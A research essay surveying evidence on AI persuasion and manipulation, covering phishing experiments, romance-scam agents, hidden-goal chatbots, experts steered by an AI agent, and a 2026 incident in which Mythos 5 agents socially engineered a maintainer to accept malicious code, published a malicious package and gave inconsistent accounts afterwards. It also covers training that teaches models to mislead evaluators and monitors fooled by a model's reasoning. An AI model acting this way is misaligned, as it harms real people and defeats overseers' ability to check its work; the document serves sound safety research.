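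Both studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows whether a newer model can find out what a person thinks when the person doesn't volunteer it. Success at planting false beliefs rose from almost zero for the two Haiku models in 2024 to 80% for GPT-5 in 2025. The Haiku models are also smaller, but the size of the jump suggests these abilities can improve quickly, so o3's 6% is not much evidence about what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

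### Reading one particular person

Working out what an individual thinks is hard for people too. The AI Security Institute tested how well humans and 35 AI models could do it, using a guessing game with 5,060 conversations. Humans were right 53% of the time, and the best frontier model about 57%. An open model, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

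The frontier model beat humans by only about four points, while the fine-tuned model beat the frontier model by up to 17. So general ability seems to have brought little skill at reading people, but specific training can bring much more. This fits the earlier MindGames study, in which changing the game's format made o1-preview far more successful. In both cases, testing the model without these changes would underestimate what someone could get it to do.

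Even 74% may be less useful than it sounds. In the earlier example with two equally common types of people, choosing the right message for everyone raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. An attacker who could tell the types apart 57% of the time would succeed with about 21% of people, and one who was right 74% of the time would succeed with about 25%. The fine-tuned model's level of accuracy would therefore capture roughly half of the possible gain, and the frontier model's about a seventh. (The guesses in the institute's game needn't be as useful to an attacker as knowing someone's type is in this example.)

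Models are better at inferring simple facts about who someone is. Nguyen cites work by Staab and others showing that language models can accurately infer an author's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from their writing, even after software has tried to anonymize it. Chen and others trained linear probes to read a user's characteristics from a model's internal activity. The probes were right 80% of the time on average in real conversations, and became more accurate as conversations went on. A model can therefore hold information about its user that never appears in its replies.

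These are mostly the kinds of facts that earlier persuasion experiments gave to models, and tailoring messages to those facts added little. A person's age and education also don't reveal much about what they know about a request or what would make them refuse it.

AI agents can also collect much more specific facts. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that searches public sources and writes a dossier on a named person. AI agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read dossiers about themselves rated them highly accurate and estimated that a human would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work.

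The agent had to infer some of what it found. It worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, and another's infidelity from the overlapping dates of two relationships. One volunteer was surprised that it had identified their father, since neither had publicly mentioned the connection. Paleka and colleagues say that the agent only occasionally finds things like affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses, but an attacker may need just one such fact.

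This is good evidence for a claim in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, untested at the time, that AI could make it worthwhile to research people whom no one would bother to investigate by hand. Relatives' names and birth dates could immediately help an attacker guess passwords and answers to security questions. To persuade someone, though, the attacker must also predict how that person will react. The volunteers judged whether the dossiers were true, which doesn't test whether an AI could use them to predict what someone would agree to.

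## Does knowing the target make phishing and fraud more effective?

An accurate dossier is useful to an attacker only if it helps get someone to act. Phishing experiments come closer to testing this than opinion surveys do, because many of the experiments count clicks or entered passwords. In these experiments, knowing something about the target generally helps, sometimes a great deal. But the most useful facts are often simple, such as a friend's name or the kind of work someone does, and knowing much more doesn't always help.

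### A message from a friend

In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected lists of friends from social networking sites and sent harmless phishing emails to Indiana University students. Some students got an email that seemed to come from a friend, while others got the same email from an invented stranger with a university address. A link in the email led to a page outside the university's website that asked for their university username and password. An attack counted as successful only if the student entered their real login details.

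The message worked on 349 of 487 students (72%) when it seemed to come from a friend, and on 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from a stranger. The text was the same in both cases, so better writing can't explain the gap. The only personal information used was the friend's name, and using it required no insight into the student's personality or beliefs.

A coding error in the experiment suggests that the rest of the message didn't need to make much sense. Because of the error, 260 other students received an email that was addressed to someone else and seemed to come from the recipients themselves. The email still succeeded with 139 of them (53%).

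The 56-point gap probably overstates the value of targeting, because an attacker who doesn't know anyone's friends may have better options than posing as a stranger. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. Clicking is a smaller step than entering a password, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the sender didn't need to know anything about individual cadets beyond the fact that cadets take colonels seriously.

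### Personal details, good writing or a plausible sender?

Most phishing experiments change several things at once. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported click rates of 19–28% for generic phishing emails, 30–44% for emails written by GPT, and 69–79% for emails written by people using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant to its reader. Combining GPT with the V-Triad gave 43–81%. The emails differed in both writing and content, so we can't tell from these figures how much the personal details contributed.

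A follow-up a year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. The researchers divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups. Generic phishing got clicks from 12% of its group, emails by human experts from 54%, emails researched and written by AI from 54%, and AI emails that a person could correct from 56%.

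The AI emails used facts about each person, such as recent projects and interests. The human experts wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group, so they needed to know only that the recipients were students or researchers. The equal click rates suggest that researching each person added little beyond knowing that they were students or researchers. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

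The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which had a click rate of 72%. The other 13 must therefore have had a rate of about 38%, which would put the AI ahead, but these groups are far too small for the comparison to be conclusive.

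In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write all the phishing messages for 180 working adults in the United States, using four levels of detail about each person's job. Each level included everything from the level before.

| Information added at each level | Responses choosing to open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Name and job title | 36.4% |
| Job responsibilities | 36.3% |
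| A coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Participants chose to open the link in 32% of messages that used only their workplace, and adding the other details raised the rate by 11 points. The coworker's name may have mattered most. In 300 of the 358 messages at the highest level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and participants chose to open the link in 47.3% of those. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58. GPT-4o decided how to use the name, so the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the Indiana result.

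The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't predict behaviour in a real inbox. About a third of their comments about personal relevance were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. Personal details also seemed to make participants less likely to report a message. When they didn't choose the link, they said they would report the message 37% of the time at the lowest level of personal detail and 28% at the highest.

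### A field test with 7,741 people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured real clicks among 7,741 employees of a German university. It reports that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. But everyone who received a personalized email had public information linked to their address, while most people who received a generic one did not. People who are easy to find online may click more because they use their work email more.

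The fairer comparison includes only people for whom public information was available. Of these, 10.0% clicked on a personalized AI email, 6.0% on a generic AI email and 4.7% on a generic email written by a person. Personalization added about four percentage points to the generic AI rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to seven. Some of this gain may come from the sender and topic, which the AI also chose to suit each recipient, rather than from personal details.

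Fluent AI writing made little difference by itself. Across all recipients of generic emails, 3.7% clicked on the AI-written version and 4.1% on the human-written one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) also compared AI-written and human-written phishing, among about 9,000 university employees. Czybik and colleagues summarize its result as showing that AI can match human writers.

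Surprisingly, personalization worked worst on the people with the most public information. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with more than 12% for people with low or medium amounts. The AI's emails to them included fewer specific details from their profiles and were less faithful to the facts there. These people may also be warier in general, but they clicked on generic AI emails only slightly less often than other people did, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

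A human writer used the same kind of information much better than the AI did. A senior security researcher spent five minutes researching and two minutes writing to each of 100 randomly chosen people, using the same set of invented senders as the AI. These emails had a click rate of 24.2%. Since the facts and senders were similar, the difference must come largely from choosing what to say, a skill that a dossier doesn't supply.

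The result depends on one person's skill, and the researchers used small AI models that they could run on their own hardware. Heiding and colleagues used stronger models and found no gap between AI and human experts. Humans may therefore have already lost their advantage over the best models of late 2026, which neither experiment tested.

### Longer contact

A scammer who talks to someone for weeks can learn about them during the conversation, whereas a phishing email usually has one chance to work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build emotional trust before steering the victim into a fake investment. They had 22 people text for a week with two partners, both presented as human, though one was an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for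 the human operators.

In a group of 22, those percentages represent about ten people and four people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The experiment covered building trust but not stealing savings. It also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the target, because both partners could learn about the participant as they talked. The AI may have done better because it was more attentive or more agreeable.

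The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked. Workers used early conversations mainly to decide whom to pursue. They asked about a person's job, family, hobbies and investment experience, and dropped people who seemed unlikely to pay. The value of targeting does not include this benefit of choosing victims.

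Chatbots can also use a conversation to collect private information. In *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 84 people in China asked chatbots for help with study, work or everyday life. Some chatbots were secretly set up to obtain a particular kind of information, such as financial details. One version chose tactics based on its estimate of how willing and able the user was to share information. It succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 56.8% for a version that chose tactics at random.

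The adaptive chatbot's lead was about 17 percentage points in that comparison, but only ten over a version that used the best single deceptive tactic on everyone, which succeeded 63.3% of the time. Even the ten-point lead is doubtful, because the experiment had 14 combinations of goal and tactics, with about six people in each if they were evenly divided. The adaptive chatbot also obtained only slightly more of the information sought, an average of 1.02 items per conversation compared with 0.96. The researchers didn't check whether what people disclosed was true.

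### Do psychological tactics help?

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI needs explicit psychological tactics to manipulate people. In the study, 233 people made hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the choice with a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or an AI with the same kind of goal and a set of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

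| AI | Financial choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would make the effect somewhat smaller.)

Adding tactics didn't increase harmful choices in either setting. It seemed to make the AI easier to detect in financial conversations, where 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the AI with only a hidden goal. When people rated the options instead of choosing one, the tactics appeared to help a little with financial decisions and hurt a little with emotional ones.

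Psychology may still be useful to a manipulator. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion and may use familiar tactics without being told to. The result suggests that the person giving the AI its goal doesn't need to understand these tactics, and so needs less skill.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their chatbots succeeded in only 32.7% of conversations when they had a hidden goal but no tactics (the paper also gives this figure as 20.2%), and they did better with every set of tactics. The tasks may explain the difference. An AI advising someone on a purchase can simply recommend the wrong product, while one helping with exam preparation has to find a way to bring up the user's finances.

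### Skill or labour?

AI clearly saves an attacker labour. When Heiding and colleagues prepared emails for four targets by hand, they spent an average of 34 minutes on each target, including 23 minutes of research. Their AI tool did the same work for about four cents per email. The small models in the German test cost about three cents per email and took about 45 seconds of computing, while the human writer needed seven minutes.

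For an attacker who can choose among many victims, the AI's lower cost matters more than its lower success rate. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the seven minutes a person spends on each email cost about $4. With a click rate of 24.2%, that is about $17 per click, compared with about 30 cents for the AI's emails. An attacker who has to get past one particular employee would still prefer the human's higher success rate and could easily spend the seven minutes.

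Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but their calculation understates what human experts would earn. It counts half an hour of expert work for every recipient, although the whole group received the same email. With US wages and a middle estimate of how many clicks lead to money, the experts lose about $31 an hour and the AI makes about $66. If the half hour were divided among 24 recipients, the experts would make about $48. AI's advantage is therefore much larger when the targets are too different to receive the same message.

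Much of the work in a scam already required little skill. Gressel and colleagues examined a scam operation of about 300 people in which 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust. These workers followed playbooks and often copied prepared messages, so new ones needed little social skill. Senior staff took over to extract the money. Replacing the 87% with AI would mainly save labour, although it would also remove the need to house and control a large workforce.

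Automation can increase the technical skill required. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to build, or about $16,000 of a machine-learning engineer's time. At average global wages, it would still need between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets to break even, depending on how many clicks lead to money. Here technical work replaces time spent studying people, the opposite of knowledge of people replacing technical skill. An attacker who buys or copies a finished tool needs little technical skill and little time to study targets.

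### Are people the weakest link?

Francia and colleagues reject the common description of people as the weakest link in security, because workload, time pressure, workplace habits and poor technical defences all affect whether someone falls for a message. In their study, more than 93% of participants were somewhat or very confident that they could spot phishing, but neither confidence nor past exposure to phishing clearly predicted who would choose to open the link.

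The evidence on staff training is mixed. Phishing exercises at the German university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a similar generic email in the later experiment had a rate of 4.1%. The lower rate might reflect better awareness, but holidays or unused accounts could also explain it. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and others in which people clicked less often if they had been warned. They also cite several studies in which training worked and several that found limited effects, including *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by Ho and others (2025).

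The employees in Germany had all received a warning and links to training materials shortly before the emails arrived, and one in ten still clicked on the AI's personalized version. Heiding and colleagues doubt that training will be enough, because people often pay little attention to it and forget what they learn.

Training also helps less when an attacker can try many employees and needs only one success. Even if it cut the click rate from 10% to 5%, at least one of 100 employees would almost certainly click. But it would halve the chance of success for an attacker who needs one particular employee. Training could also prompt people to report attacks sooner, which click rates don't measure.

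Software can catch some messages before anyone has to judge them. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails, but in Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, though that sample is too small to rule out too many false alarms in a real inbox. Romance-baiting is harder to detect because the conversations look like ordinary friendship, and the popular safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tried caught none of them.

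A login that cannot be phished is a much stronger defence against password theft than asking everyone to be careful. At Indiana, 72% of students who thought a friend had written to them gave up a working password. If the university had required security keys like Cloudflare's, those passwords alone would not have let an attacker in. The attack on Cloudflare was one incident rather than a controlled trial, but the keys' protection doesn't depend on how convincing the message is.

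None of the phishing experiments included such a login, so they measure how often people fall for an attack, not how often the attacker gets in. A click can still lead someone to install harmful software, so Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting what each account can access.

Secure logins do much less against fraud that doesn't require a stolen password. Victims of romance scams send the money themselves, and people talking to a manipulative chatbot type in their own private information. In the FBI complaint data that Francia and colleagues cite, the highest median losses come from business email compromise, where criminals often impersonate an executive or supplier. An employee who believes such a message can log in securely and approve the payment.

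## What happens when the target is the person checking the work?

An employee who approves payments is an overseer, so the safeguard is only as good as the employee's checking.

People in persuasion experiments usually have little reason to resist. Someone who changes their mind about school uniforms loses nothing, and Moore and colleagues told the human targets in their game to listen to the other player. An overseer, by contrast, has a duty to reject inadequate work, can usually take time to review it or ask for evidence, and may expect some of the work to be deceptive.

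An overseer can also consult other people, although this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fifth of bad submissions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of bad submissions get past both. If both rely on the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same ones, and the second reviewer then catches very few that the first missed.

Refusing submissions also causes problems. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions are malicious, and a reviewer catches nine of them but wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. About 50 of the reviewer's roughly 59 refusals are mistakes. People whose good work is repeatedly refused will complain, and a reviewer who rarely sees a real attack may start to relax.

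### Experts who followed a coin flip

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial of how much an AI agent influences experts. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people who work in causal inference (using data to estimate the effect of something) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy.

The participants knew the methods but not the subject. According to a Chinese news account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all of them had passed a test of causal inference. A German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that almost a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less, so "expert" slightly overstates the experience of some of them.

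Participants had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or discontinue a paid advisory service for its members. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity. Each participant therefore had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation, each between two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
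|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | How farms changed over time | How farms differ, after statistical adjustment |
| Farms to assess | Those using the service | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | According to production |

Any of these choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to decide whether the service met the board's target.

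For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent's hidden instructions were to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it 50% of the time if the agent had no influence, so the 86% includes many choices they would have made anyway. Participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, and this difference is a better measure of influence. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, its opinion determined roughly 72% of the choices.

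The relevant comparison is therefore between people whose agents favoured different options, not between people with and without AI. Another group worked without AI, but its 11 analysts had chosen not to use it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. That is about six analyses out of 11, compared with three out of 50. The people who declined AI may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the agent improved the work and that following its advice was reasonable.

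The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is less certain than the main result, but it suggests that an overseer who examines only the conclusion could miss most of the influence on it.

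### How many of them noticed?

Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 77% of participants repeated the agent's points when they explained their choices afterwards, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Six participants worked out that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

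The evidence doesn't fully support Wright's further claim that participants adopted the agent's reasoning "apparently completely unconsciously". Someone asked to justify a statistical method will normally give the reasons for it without saying who suggested them, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes more cautiously that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

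Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. When it agreed, they switched only about 7% of the time, based on the published difference of 53 percentage points.

According to KIberblick, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

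None of this required a model of the individual participant. A coin flip had determined which side the agent would argue for before the conversation began. The agent could adapt its wording, but the result looks more like the political experiments in which AI persuaded people by supplying plenty of arguments. Technical skill may also explain much of the result, since the agent was writing the code and had probably earned some trust by doing so competently.

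Experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably protect participants, according to IT之家. The study had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to think aloud while doing a data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more work got further, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts were more inclined to break the task into parts and check the agent's output closely, so they finished less of the assessment. Expertise may therefore help people catch mistakes, even if it doesn't stop them from adopting an agent's preference between two reasonable methods.

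This distinction limits what Anthropic's trial shows about overseers. Every option was defensible, so participants weren't approving bad work. They were also working with a helpful assistant instead of checking a stranger's submission. Sabour and colleagues tested harmful options, and *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that 76% to 87% of participants described the AI advisers with hidden goals as helpful. But those participants were making hypothetical personal decisions and had no duty to check anyone's work. Neither experiment included suspicious experts with a reason to refuse.

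The trial is more worrying for work with no single right answer. A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't object to either measure of productivity. If the same model helps many teams, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement. Agents have preferences even when nobody assigns them. According to KIberblick, an agent with no instructions to favour a side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. The researchers suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own.

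### The maintainer who refused

An incident in July 2026 involved an overseer with a much clearer reason to refuse. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran this cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations outside the test.

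In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used social engineering to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the agents' other actions had limited effects outside the test.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the count overstates the number of separate attacks.

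AISI had allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the task's limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden social engineering.

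AISI cautions that the incident involved few events under very specific conditions, and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In its first report of the incident, AISI also could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world.

### Did the model know the people were real?

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of a simulation, the attempt would be weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive real people. AISI investigated this by recreating the test in a simulated environment, where no outsiders could be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real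 people.

Anthropic found something similar when it assessed four other incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while taking harmful actions on the real internet. When researchers edited the record of that run to make the environment look more real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

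Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when asked about its actions afterwards, and those answers were more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see them. A person checking an AI model's work can't rely on the model's own account of what it understood.

In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 across similar tests. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

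Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were strongest in Mythos 5. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. That seems right here, because a model that concludes this for bad reasons in a test might also do so outside one.

### Could a technically weaker model have done the same?

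Although the incident is good evidence that an AI agent can choose to go through a person without anyone suggesting it, it is poor evidence that skill with people can replace technical skill. Mythos 5 was a technically strong model working on a technical challenge, the route it chose also required it to write code for the maintainer to accept, and it failed. Demonstrating that skill with people can replace technical skill would require a case where a model with weak technical skills got past an overseer and reached a goal it couldn't reach by technical means.

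The five other models in the test took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. They may have been able to do what Mythos 5 did but less inclined to try. The sample is also small. If each run had a 5% chance of such an action, 44 independent runs would produce none about one time in ten.

The incident also doesn't show that knowing the target helped. AISI reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers before trying to get its code approved. The maintainer refused anyway. Even if the maintainer had approved the code, it would be unclear how much the research helped, because there was no attempt without it for comparison.

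One refusal is equally weak evidence that overseers are hard to fool. A maintainer who approves half of all such requests would still have had an even chance of refusing this one. AISI concludes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. One member of the public, for instance, suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. The next person an attacker targets might not take that precaution.

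In a contrasting case among Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model could publish the package without a maintainer's approval. The two cases differ in many ways, but the lack of an overseer seems to have made this attack easier.

### How training can make wrong answers convincing

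An AI model can also mislead an overseer without intending to. Developers often train models by having people judge their answers and reinforcing the ones people prefer. If evaluators make predictable mistakes, this training can reward answers that exploit those mistakes.

Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem. Half of its wrong answers are brief and half are long and detailed. Evaluators accept 20% of the brief ones and 60% of the detailed ones, because errors are harder to spot in a long answer. In a simplified form of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often evaluators approve it:

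new share of x = old share of x × approval rate of x ÷ average approval rate.

Evaluators approve 40% of the answers at first. After one round of training, 75% of the answers are detailed, and evaluators approve 50% of all answers. After a second round, 90% are detailed and evaluators approve 56% overall, though every answer is still wrong. Real training methods are more complicated, but they can create the same pressure whenever approval doesn't match correctness.

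Training adjusts the model toward answers that evaluators approve, much as password-guessing software is fitted to the small changes people make to old passwords. This calculation doesn't represent what an evaluator knows, believes or wants, so the result is closer to a population model than to theory of mind. If the same person judges all the answers, training could also adapt the model to that person's weaknesses without anyone describing them to it.

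Wen and others (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgments. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to check answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions. Training made the models better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

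The time limit matters, because an overseer who can spend a day testing a program will find errors that someone with ten minutes would miss. But many real overseers are short of time too. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems in use at the end of 2026.

Anthropic later investigated why Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing an attack. The researchers found examples of this biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more training on safe behaviour reduced it. They couldn't identify a single cause. These results are some evidence against the idea that training steadily makes models better at excusing themselves, but they don't directly test Wen and colleagues' finding, which concerned training on the approval of human evaluators.

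A model's biased reasoning can mislead whoever checks it. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward and looks for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the PyPI attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake. The filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity would have stopped the attack, but they were off during the test.

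## How do current safety evaluations test skill with people?

Several AI developers and research institutes now test whether models can manipulate people, but the people in these tests are usually forming an opinion or choosing a product, and are almost never guarding anything. Tests of hacking skill, by contrast, include many safeguards but rarely involve a person.

The tests also measure different things under similar names. Willingness is how often a model tries to manipulate someone, whether or not anyone asked it to. Ability is how well it could manipulate people if someone drew out its best performance. Effect is how much it changes real people's beliefs or actions. A model that refuses every request might manipulate people very well once someone retrains it to comply, and a model that readily makes threats might convince nobody.

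### Who tracks manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its models. The policy sets "critical capability levels", thresholds above which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Under the April 2026 version (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

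Elon Musk's company xAI also tests for harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, alongside sections on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its results. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot easily test for this directly, because an ethical experiment cannot seriously harm its participants.

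In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion as a separate tracked category from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The revised policy leaves persuasion to other measures, such as investigating influence operations and limiting the use of OpenAI's products for political campaigning. Under the new criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

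In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Earlier that year, it had published an experiment on how persuasive its models were.

### DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. Some then read cards arguing for one side. Others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the AI, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

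One version of the AI had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make up facts. The other also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it with bonus money by donating to a campaign, investing it or giving it up for a trial of a supplement.

The table gives percentages calculated from the study's raw counts. The first three rows include only people who initially opposed the side the cards or the AI argued for.

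| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed many more opinions on policy and finance than the cards did, but its effect on what people did with their money was much smaller, and statistically clear only in finance. This is a good reason to measure actions as well as opinions, since an attacker usually needs the target to do something.

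Instructions to manipulate changed the AI's behaviour a lot but didn't consistently make it more successful. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. But the share of people who switched sides on policy rose only from 46% to 49%, which could easily be chance. On health, the instructions clearly raised the share, from 41% to 55%. In finance, they didn't clearly get more people to switch, but they did strengthen more people's existing views. Sabour and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from giving an AI psychological tactics. In DeepMind's policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less success, but the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the AI may have used them when a conversation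 was already going badly.

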